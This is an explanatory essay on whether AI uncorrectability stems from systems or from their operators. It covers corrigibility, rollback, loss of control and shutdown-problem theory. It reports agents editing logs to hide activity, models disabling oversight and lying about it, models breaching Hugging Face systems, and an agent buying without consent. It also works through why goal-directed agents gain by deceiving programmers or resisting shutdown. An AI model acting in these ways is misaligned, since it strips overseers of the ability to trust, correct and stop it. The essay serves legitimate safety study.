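# Whether uncorrectability belongs to the AI system or to its operators' incentives and infrastructure

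## What it takes to correct a deployed AI system

An AI system is uncorrectable when people can no longer fix it in time while it is running. They may fail to notice a fault, be unable to trace it, or decide not to act on it. If they do act, they may be unable to stop the system or restore what it changed. The problem became practical when companies began to let AI systems send email, edit customer records and move money, because a person can throw away a bad draft but not a payment that has already left the account. Researchers and companies disagree about the cause. Some attribute the problem to the system, which may resist shutdown, hide what it does or copy itself. Others attribute it to the system's operators, who may be reluctant to halt something profitable or may never have built a way to halt it.

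### Models, systems and operators

A model is a trained neural network, including its weights, the numbers set by training. By itself it only turns an input into an output. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and prompts (written instructions) that let it act. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. The difference between model and system matters here because an engineer can replace an agent's model without changing the agent's passwords or unfinished jobs.

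A developer designs, builds or adapts models or systems, and a deployer puts them to use. The operator is whoever runs a system and could stop it. One company may fill all three roles. But when a retailer rents a developer's model and builds a purchasing agent around it, only the retailer can halt the agent itself, and only the developer can cut off the model behind it.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept, and not undermine, attempts to correct it or shut it down. It is a property of the system alone, so it does not determine whether anyone can correct the system. If an operator kept no record of what a perfectly corrigible agent did, the agent is uncorrectable. An agent disposed to resist correction may still be easy to correct if it is weak and runs on one machine with no network connection.

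Official definitions mostly concern control, which is narrower than correction. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes control as the ability to supervise an AI system and change or stop its unwanted behavior. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Neither definition covers repair, so a company could meet both and shut down its agent on the first attempt, but still not know how to recover the money it lost.

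### The five steps

An opinion article in Gulf News uses the example of a hypothetical agent in a payment workflow, to which this section adds some detail. A company's agent reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and sends payment instructions to the bank. One morning it accepts a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks, updates the supplier's record and pays four invoices into a stranger's account.

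Somebody has to notice the problem. In this case it may well be the supplier, who calls to ask about the missing payment. Operators are often poorly placed to see the harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the deployer of one agent would not observe what happens after that agent passes infectious code or prompts to somebody else's agent. Operators also miss problems when they have no monitoring or ignore it, and when a system conceals its actions. Monitoring can catch problems quickly. On 28 July 2026, alarms at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor, and staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes.

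Tracing a harm to its cause means finding out which agent sent the instruction, which document it relied on, and what else it did around the same time. The company can do this only if it kept records at the time. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, states that software that does not record the consequences of an action when it takes the action cannot reverse them later, even in principle. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends logs that tie each action to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. Missing logs are the operator's failure, but a system can also tamper with the records. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* reports that agents in AISI's testing edited their earlier activity to look harmless after alarms went off.

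Then someone with authority must decide to act, the step that most clearly belongs to people. Engineers may know how to disconnect the agent while only the finance department knows what a day without payments would cost, and neither may be sure who has the final word. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC tells organisations to decide before deployment who monitors an agent, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. A rule can also make pausing the default. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's policy for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity in question unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, operators stop the activity before tracing is complete, which is often sensible. A system can still affect the decision by giving its operators a false account of what happened.

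A capable AI system might resist being stopped, and its operator might have no working stop mechanism, meaning any technical way of halting a system. Even if the agent complies and the mechanism works, the agent's own process is only one of those running. If a company's agent has already sent a payment instruction to a bank, halting the agent does not cancel the instruction, and the company has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still open to recall. For related reasons, the NCSC says in its August 2026 guidance that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the link between an agent and the machines that run its model.

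Last comes restoring what the system changed, which needs saved copies, authority over the affected records and, very often, other people's cooperation.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The five steps fit that loop fairly well, with noticing and tracing as sensing, and stopping and restoring as intervention. Their list of failures includes indicators that lag behind events, paralysis among decision-makers, and badly timed actions. They add that whoever is in control also needs enough reach and reaction time to deal with whatever disturbs the plan, a condition that a checklist of steps can hide. Without enough reaction time, the company in the example might carry out every step competently by Thursday but have already lost the money on Tuesday.

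### What "rollback" covers

Engineers use "rollback" to mean returning a system, or the data it changed, to an earlier state. In discussions of AI, the word covers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

Withdrawing a model version is the easiest of them. The developer or deployer takes the faulty version out of service and restores the previous one. Even this involves more than one file. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what a complete recovery package may need, including the earlier configuration, matching versions of the tools and the settings that route requests. In the invoice case, a withdrawal might prevent a fifth bad payment, but it does nothing about the four already made.

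Restoring data that the agent changed is harder, because other people keep working on it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* with small text files. They let an agent's tool edit a file, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring the whole saved copy erased the second writer's work in all eight trials. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was for a person to resolve. They chose these cases to expose the problem, so the results don't show how often it happens in real offices, but the mechanism is general. Restoring the supplier list from last night's backup would remove the forged bank details along with every genuine correction clerks had made since.

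Undoing a system's effects on other people is a separate problem. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has already seen, received or acted on the change. The four payments fail the last two requirements. A leaked document fails only the last, but a backup cannot undo the disclosure. The remaining option is compensation, such as a refund, and some harms cannot be compensated.

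Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 software tools by how recoverable their effects are. Agents can call these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools in the draft registry |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since the tool changes nothing outside | 333 |
| Restorable | A saved earlier state that the agent's own authority can write back and no outsider has seen changed | 31 |
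| Compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | 18 |
| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible: disclosure, destruction or the like | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are labeled irreversible. These labels are drafts, and each reflects the broadest effect a tool can have, which raises the count. But when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with only 75 of 148 labels, and nearly all his disagreements put the tool in a worse class. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it seems fairly safe to conclude that a large part of what agents can do cannot be undone by a command.

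There is little research on repair. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it covers, and mechanisms that reverse outside effects such as payments were even rarer. Where such mechanisms exist, someone has to bear the burden. Banks can void fraudulent transactions, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that online merchants may resist reversible orders because they make demand harder to predict. It also warns of moral hazard, because developers and users have less reason to watch their agents if actions become easy to undo.

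### Two accounts of why correction fails

On the system account, the problem originates in the model. Developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly, through feedback that may be mistaken and examples from which the model may generalise in unintended ways, so they can end up with a system that pursues a goal nobody asked for. If that system can also plan and deceive, correction becomes an obstacle to its goal. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee. Even without any wish to survive, the machine has an incentive to make itself hard to switch off, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. This problem most affects noticing and tracing faults, because ordinary logs and alarms are designed for systems that do not work against them, and even a willing operator cannot act on a fault that stays hidden. In February 2026 Bengio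 and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they also described laboratory cases in which models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. That July, OpenAI's research models bypassed the controls on a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On the operator account, the AI system itself is seldom the obstacle to correction. Software stops when somebody cuts off its computing power, and if nobody does, the explanation usually lies in the operator's incentives or infrastructure. Either problem can occur without the other. One manager may have an excellent off switch but leave it alone because the agent earns money, while another may urgently want to stop an agent but find that nobody knows which servers it runs on. Bengio and colleagues observe that deployers may face pressure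 to cut back on safeguards, such as limits on what a system can reach, when those are expensive or slow to develop. The account's great advantage is simplicity, since it requires no assumptions about what a model pursues and covers the forged bank notice as readily as a dramatic escape. Its weakness is the assumption that the off switch will keep working even when a capable system has some reason to interfere with it.

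### Active and passive loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* draws a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by obscuring what it does or making itself difficult to shut down. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising oversight, either by delegating important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to supervise meaningfully, or by trusting systems so much that they no longer check them. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

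Passive loss of control has experimental support, at least on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Researchers have nevertheless focused mostly on active scenarios, as the 2025 report acknowledges, and the loss-of-control chapter in its 2026 successor covers only those. Some people outside academia emphasise the passive kind instead. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, a campaign group's summary of a podcast, calls a gradual and voluntary handover far more probable than a sudden takeover, but gives no estimate to support this.

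Active loss of control does not correspond exactly to the system account, nor passive loss of control to the operator account. A system may actively resist shutdown because a person designed or instructed it to, in which case the cause is human. An operator may also watch an agent closely and want to stop it but have no means of doing so. This case is neither active nor passive, because the system is not resisting and the operator has not given up oversight. Bengio and colleagues separate intrinsic factors from extrinsic ones by dividing the conditions for losing control into a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them harmfully and the environment in which people deploy it.

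The definition of loss of control has changed. In 2025 it meant that there was "no clear path to regaining control", while the main text of the 2026 report says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the distinction between "costly" and "impossible". The "costly" cases are harder to attribute to the system or its operator alone, because how costly it is to stop a system depends partly on what the system does in response and partly on what its operator built beforehand and is now prepared to lose.

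The invoice agent's failure shows that both explanations can fit the same case. A model that flagged the forged notice might have prevented the loss, and so might a bank connection that held every payment to a new account for a day. When correction fails, which change would have made it succeed?

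## How to tell whether a failure belongs to the system or its operators

Asking which change would have made correction succeed is only one way to decide whether a failure belongs to the system or its operators. Someone who blames the model for an incident may mean that the model would have the same fault in any deployment, that a better model would have prevented the incident, that the model's behaviour was the main cause, or that its developer should be held responsible. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and people who disagree about an incident are often defending different ones.

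### Four meanings of "belongs to"

The invoice agent accepted a forged notice and paid a stranger. If the model behind it accepts such notices at every company that uses it, the weakness belongs to the system in the sense that every deployment has it. Similarly, if every company that earns money from an agent hesitates to switch it off, whichever model the agent runs on, the hesitation comes with being an operator.

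A failure can also belong to a factor in the sense that changing that factor alone would prevent it. This can be true of more than one factor at once. In the invoice case, either a more suspicious model or a one-day hold on payments would have prevented the failure. So a model may have a weakness in every deployment even though an operator can prevent the failure without changing the model.

Identifying the main cause of a particular event takes a further judgement. A house fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but investigators name the spark because it was unusual and oxygen is always there. The choice depends partly on what the investigator regards as normal. Accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face differ in this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names both the actions of the company's models, which were misaligned with their assigned tasks,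 and the company's own arrangements, which included reduced safeguards and vulnerable shared infrastructure. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank IAPS, also cites a combination of advanced capabilities and gaps in alignment and control. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security vendor Recorded Future, expresses more concern about what the operators failed to do than about the models' ability to carry out an attack.

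These verdicts fit the same facts. An analyst who expects capable models to look for a way out will focus on the missing safeguard, while one who expects every test environment to have a hole will focus on the model. Recorded Future also sells security products to operators, which is a reason to give its emphasis less weight.

Who should answer for a failure is a question of law and ethics, and it may be someone who did little to cause it. Under the least-cost-avoider principle, for example, liability falls on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If the bank could have held the payments at almost no cost, it might owe the money even though it neither forged the notice nor built the agent. An AI system cannot pay damages, so a failure never belongs to the system in this sense. Blaming the system usually means asking its developer to answer for the failure, and proof that an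 operator was careless does not settle whether the developer should also pay.

### Comparing operators and comparing models

The claim that changing one factor would remove the failure is the easiest of these to test. An experimenter can run the same model under two operators, or two models under the same operator.

Suppose a careful company and a careless one use the same model, but only the careful one holds payments to new accounts. If only the careless company loses money, then the model does not cause the loss under every operator, and changing the operator is enough to prevent it. The model may still be partly at fault, because the careless company might also have avoided the loss by using a model that flags forged notices. Testing this requires comparing two models at that company.

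Seeing a failure under two operators does not prove that it occurs in every deployment, because a third operator might avoid it, and one such success would refute the claim. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how hard it is to assess a component apart from its use, with the example of an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer may fit one motor to each wheel or use motors only for the rear wheels, and an engineer who wants to certify the motor by itself has to analyse every such arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more uses to analyse than a motor does.

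Testing only one factor at a time can also mislead. Suppose the better model needs several hours of cross-checking before it flags the notice, by which time an ordinary payment has left the bank, and nobody looks at a held payment unless something has flagged it. The company then keeps its money only if it has both the better model and the hold. If it starts with neither and adds just one, it still loses the money, so each account appears to be wrong although both factors matter. The experimenter needs to test all four combinations to see this.

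Researchers have run crossed experiments of this kind on AI agents, but they measured task success, rule-following or safety scores, not correction. They varied the harness (also called a scaffold), the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. A harness is part of the AI system, but deployers often choose it, so these experiments capture some of what an operator decides. They don't test whether anyone would be willing to stop the agent.

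*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, in 60,112 scored evaluations. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, but one scaffold, which splits a question among several workers and merges their answers, had opposite effects on two models. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The size and direction of this scaffold's effect on safety therefore depend on the model. Some of the effect may be an artefact of measurement, because the scaffold stripped the multiple-choice options from most of the questions that workers received, and Gringras found that question format alone moves scores by roughly 5 to 20 points.

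*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a similar reversal in compliance with banking conduct rules. Of four models, qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant under a harness with a reviewer, at 93.6 per cent, and the least compliant when it could reach the bank's policy only through search, at 82.1 per cent. A bank that chose the most compliant model under one harness could therefore have the least compliant one under another. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test of whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

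Part of an outcome may come from the combination of model and harness rather than from either alone. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates an "interaction residual" for each pairing of a model with a harness, based on how often the pair finishes its runs normally and returns a usable result, right or wrong. The residual is the difference between the pair's actual rate and the rate expected if the effects of model and harness simply added up. That expected rate is the model's average plus the harness's average, minus the average for all pairs. With invented figures of 75 per cent for the model, 80 for the harness and 78 for all pairs, the expected rate is 77 per cent. If the pair reaches only 60, the residual is minus 17 points. Such residuals changed sign from one benchmark to another in the study, so a pairing that suits one kind of work may be bad for another.

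Anyone who expresses blame in percentages has to decide where to count this interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on medical tasks, defines the "harness share" of the variation in scores as the harness's own effect plus the interaction. One could equally well count the interaction on the model's side. If the harness alone accounted for 10 per cent of the variation, the model alone for 20 and the interaction for 30, the harness share would be 40 per cent by the published definition and 10 per cent by the alternative.

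The Hugging Face intrusion offers a rough comparison of two models under one operator. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion primarily to a highly capable internal research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Since OpenAI ran both, their unequal roles suggest that the model mattered. This is weak evidence because the two models may not have had the same tasks or opportunities. It also concerns which model did the harm, not whether OpenAI could correct that model.

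### A worked example

Whether a failure belongs to the system or its operator can change even when the operator stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that correcting an agent requires three things: the operator must decide in time to stop it (probability 0.5), the stop mechanism must work (0.8), and the system must not defeat the mechanism (0.9). If the three are independent, correction succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

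Suppose somebody fixes one factor completely, raising its probability to 1, and leaves the others unchanged. The right-hand column of the table shows the same calculation for a system that leaves the mechanism intact only 20% of the time.

| What somebody fixes | System leaves the mechanism intact 0.9 of the time | System leaves the mechanism intact 0.2 of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.36 | 0.08 |
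| The operator's decision | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| The stop mechanism | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| The system | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With the mostly compliant system, the operator account is the better guide to what to fix, because making the operator act promptly doubles the chance of success, while making the system perfectly compliant adds only four points. With the resistant system, fixing the operator still doubles the chance, but only from 0.08 to 0.16, while making the system perfectly compliant multiplies it by five. The operator is equally slow in both cases, so evidence that operators were the weak point with one generation of systems does not show that they will be with the next.

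When every factor has to succeed, completely fixing the factor with the lowest probability always helps most, but complete fixes are rare. Raising the operator's figure from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the overall probability of success by 1.2, slightly less than the 1.25 from making the stop mechanism perfect. A company with a limited budget may sensibly start with the mechanism even if its managers' hesitation is the bigger problem.

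Shares of blame are less stable than this ranking because they depend on the order of the fixes. With the mostly compliant system, fixing everything raises the chance of success from 0.36 to 1, a gain of 0.64. If the company fixes the operator first, then the mechanism, then the system, the gains are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.10. In the reverse order, the system contributes 0.04, the mechanism 0.10 and the operator 0.50. The operator's share is therefore 56 per cent in the first order and 78 per cent in the second. Economists sometimes use the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives the operator 67 per cent, the mechanism 22 and the system 11. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but it adds no new fact about what happened.

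Multiplying the numbers gives the exact total without assuming independence if each number is measured only over the cases where the previous step succeeded. The 0.8 would then be the chance that the mechanism works when the operator tries to use it. If the numbers are overall rates instead, the true total could be anywhere from 0.20, if no two failures ever coincided, to 0.50, if the mechanism and the system failed only when the operator did nothing.

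A more serious difficulty is that fixing one factor may change another. A system that gives its operator a false account of events lowers the chance of a timely decision, so replacing that system would raise two of the three numbers. Even a verified stop mechanism depends in part on the system it is supposed to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a paper on machines that learn what people want, proposes a small shutdown module whose code engineers could rigorously verify, and which should work even if the programmers made large errors elsewhere. But the proposal requires that the rest of the system have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it.

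A backup can also fail from the same cause as the mechanism it backs up, which safety engineers call common cause failure. McDermid and colleagues give the examples of a flood or a loss of cooling, either of which can disable several components at almost the same time. If two stop mechanisms each work 80% of the time and fail independently, at least one would work 96% of the time. If both fail only when the same network connection goes down, adding the second mechanism leaves the figure at 80%.

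### Intrinsic and extrinsic factors

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk research organisation Apollo Research, divides the causes much as Bengio and colleagues do. The intrinsic factors are the system's capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in actual use). The extrinsic factors are the deployment context, the affordances (the resources and openings for action available to the system) and the permissions (what people have authorised it to do). Within the same military environment, a system that transcribes archive documents poses a different risk from one that helps to select targets. An agent may have the technical means to reach a social media site (an affordance) but no permission to post there.

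Stix and colleagues mention an incident that shows how the two kinds of factor combine. A user told an OpenAI agent to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and the agent bought it without asking. OpenAI had trained the agent to request consent before irreversible actions, but the training had not produced a reliable propensity to ask. The purchase also required an affordance, in this case a way to pay. Withholding it would have prevented the purchase without any improvement in the model, but it would also have prevented purchases the user wanted.

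Stix and colleagues direct their advice at the extrinsic factors because researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities a system would need to cause a loss of control, what smaller abilities make up each of these, or at what level they become dangerous. There is also no accepted way to judge several moderate capabilities in combination. A policymaker who wants to act before these questions are settled can already ask whether an agent needs access to email. Stix and colleagues accept that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", and they present their own as complementary.

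The *Playbook* bases its case on what people can act on today, so the case would stand even if the intrinsic factors turned out to be more dangerous. Poor understanding of a cause is not evidence that the cause is small. The *Playbook* therefore doesn't show that loss of control is mainly a matter of deployment. Stix and colleagues expect restrictions on deployment to weaken over time, both because wider access makes systems more useful and because more advanced systems might persuade people to grant it or find a way around the limits. They warn of an eventual "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability that a single malfunction could set off a loss of control.

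The division between system and operator is also imperfect. Propensities are what a system tends to do in real deployment, under real prompts and safety mechanisms, so an observer can only measure them in a setting that somebody has arranged. Context, affordances and permissions determine what a system can reach, but they do not include an operator's willingness to give up a profitable service. A company could limit an agent's permissions exactly as the *Playbook* recommends and still refuse to turn it off.

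### Whether safety is a property of the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further and argues that, with a few exceptions, safety questions about a model are meaningless until someone specifies where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may look like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, because the harmful part is in the linked page or attachment, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A developer who wanted the model to refuse every phishing email would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

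They prefer to detect misuse afterwards because the model lacks information that an analyst has. An analyst reviewing an account can look at hundreds of queries together, and sometimes at the resulting attack, while the model has to respond to each request as it arrives. They also suggest that people believe in safe models partly because the belief is convenient. If safety were a property of the model, a company would be liable only when its guarantees failed.

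The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say the essay is mainly about misuse and that its reasoning applies "less strongly" to many other failures, such as accidents, which they do not analyse in full. They allow exceptions even within misuse, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also see some value in work on the model.

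Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. He thinks that choosing between them takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This sensibly corrects the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but disagrees less with the essay itself, which already allows exceptions. O'Keefe defines a "model property" by where it is useful to intervene, which is close to asking whether changing the model would remove the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask whether anyone could certify a model as safe in every deployment, so both positions can be right.

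Part of this argument also applies to correction. A model's weights do not record whether the company kept backups, whether the bank will recall a payment or who has authority to order a shutdown. The model may not even be able to distinguish a genuine stop instruction from a forged one. Testing the model alone therefore cannot establish that people will be able to correct the agent built on it.

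The argument is much weaker when applied to a system that resists correction. In the phishing case, a user hides the context from the model because he wants it to misjudge the request. An operator who wants to stop an agent has no such motive and can give it whatever information it needs. A model also doesn't need to know much about its surroundings to refrain from deleting logs or disabling a stop mechanism, since doing so is wrong in almost every deployment. The right way to stop sometimes depends on the job. For example, abruptly halting an agent halfway through moving a database could do damage. Such cases call for an orderly shutdown procedure, and a model that sabotaged the procedure would still be at fault.

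In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment as a risk separate from misuse and accidents. They describe a future in which control is primarily in the hands of people and organisations, and AI is advanced but not "superintelligent", an idea they consider incoherent as people usually conceive of it. Their confidence in human control thus depends on a view about how capable systems can become, which the missing-context argument does not support. In the terms of the worked example, they expect the system's figure to stay nearer to 0.9 than to 0.2.

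## Why a system with goals might resist shutdown

Theorists have reasons to expect capable systems to behave more like the resistant system in the worked example than like the mostly compliant one.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) compares MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, with an imaginary agent called Robot. MuZero does not know that people can switch it off and could not stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what its operators want. Robot has a goal, knows about its off switch and can disable it, so whether it shuts down depends partly on what Robot wants. Thornley uses "wants" to mean that Robot acts as if it wants something, which requires no view about machine minds.

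### Four conditions of corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It must tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must be corrigible too.

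Under this definition, the invoice agent would have to stop when told to, report the four payments truthfully, warn the company if the stop command no longer worked, and not pass the remaining invoices to a copy that ignores the command. An agent that always halts on command still fails the definition if it files false reports to keep its operator from ever giving the command.

Programmers can easily make a simple agent halt when somebody presses a button. Soares and colleagues point out that the difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking the programmers out of pressing it.

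### From having a goal to avoiding shutdown

The usual explanation of why an agent would choose any of those options is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed this idea. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), a critical paper, breaks the argument about shutdown into steps. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent improves its chances of reaching its goal by preserving itself. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown.

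It is hard to dispute that staying on would usually help a system achieve its goal, whether that goal is kind or selfish. A machine sent to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it has been switched off. There are exceptions, such as a delivery agent that only needs the parcels to arrive and has a replacement that will deliver them. But to rely on this exception, a designer would have to know that the agent had learned that goal and not the goal of delivering the parcels itself.

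Soares and colleagues extend the premise to changes of goal. If programmers replace an agent's goal, the agent will stop working towards its present one, so the change is a loss by the standard of the present goal. Even if the agent is intelligent enough to realise that its programmers always intended the other goal, that knowledge does not give it a reason to want its goal corrected.

An agent that would benefit from staying on will try to do so only if it acts roughly like a maximiser and nothing else it values outweighs that benefit. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The remaining step in the argument, from self-preservation to avoiding shutdown, is short, but the agent must have some means of interfering with the shutdown.

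Designers could reward the agent for shutting down, but the right size of reward is hard to set. Suppose that the agent gets 100 points for an uninterrupted run and 60 for shutting down, and that people press the button half the time. The agent expects 80 points. If deceiving its programmers takes 5 points off an uninterrupted run but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, so it deceives them. If it gets 140 points for shutting down, it would rather provoke a press, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. They also doubt that penalties for deception would help, because an agent with a reason to mislead people would look for methods that the penalty's definition had missed.

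An agent has no reason to influence its shutdown button if pressed and unpressed are always worth the same to it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent in this way. Soares and colleagues tested a variant that adds a correction to the shutdown reward, and found two defects. One is that an agent writing control software for heavy machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the correction makes up for whatever it loses by leaving the command out.

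The agent also plans as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The agent values building an arm that presses the button on tails at 10 points, because it assumes the button will stay unpressed, which would mean the coin landed heads. Such an agent might arrange its own shutdown whenever an outcome would score poorly. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

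### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she permits the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by waiting, so it has a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds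 whenever the human is rational and the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Her mistakes reduce the value of waiting by 6e because she blocks some good actions, and by 8e because she permits some bad ones, so waiting is worth 6 − 14e. This reaches zero when e is about 0.43. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better to switch itself off. If she never presses the switch, waiting is worth −2, the same as acting without asking.

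An unreliable human makes this robot cautious, because the action looks harmful on average. If the good outcome instead has a probability of 0.8, acting without asking is worth +4 and waiting is worth 8 − 12e. Waiting is then worth less than acting once the human errs more than a third of the time, so the robot acts without permission. The table gives the value of waiting, followed by the robot's best choice.

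| What the human does | Good outcome has probability 0.6 | Good outcome has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always judges correctly | 6: wait | 8: wait |
| Errs a quarter of the time | 2.5: wait | 5: wait |
| Errs half the time | −1: switch itself off | 2: act without asking |
| Never presses the switch | −2: switch itself off | 4: waiting and acting are equally good |
| Always presses the switch | 0: waiting and switching itself off are equally good | 0: act without asking |

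Even in this favourable setting, the system's reason to defer depends on what it believes about its operator's judgement. The kind of error also matters. An operator who never presses the off switch gives the system no reason to disable it, but one who presses it too readily does if the system expects its action to do good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for when the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is σ² × R − |μ| × C, where R measures how much more likely the human is to permit an action as its value rises, and C is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting only to the extent that the human's choices follow the action's value. If she presses the off switch at random, R is zero and the robot never gains by waiting.

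A robot that is certain of its goal has the least reason to wait for a human to decide whether to switch it off. If it is sure that an action is worth 10, a 5 per cent chance that the human will press the off switch by mistake lowers the value of waiting to 9.5, so it acts. This is sometimes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The danger is that a system may wrongly judge a competent operator to be as unfit to use the switch as a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also describes a robot that is too certain of what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational.

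The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, use those sources to learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry the year before. They describe an agent whose task is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but which is unsure what satisfies them. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they expect it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

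### Thornley's theorems

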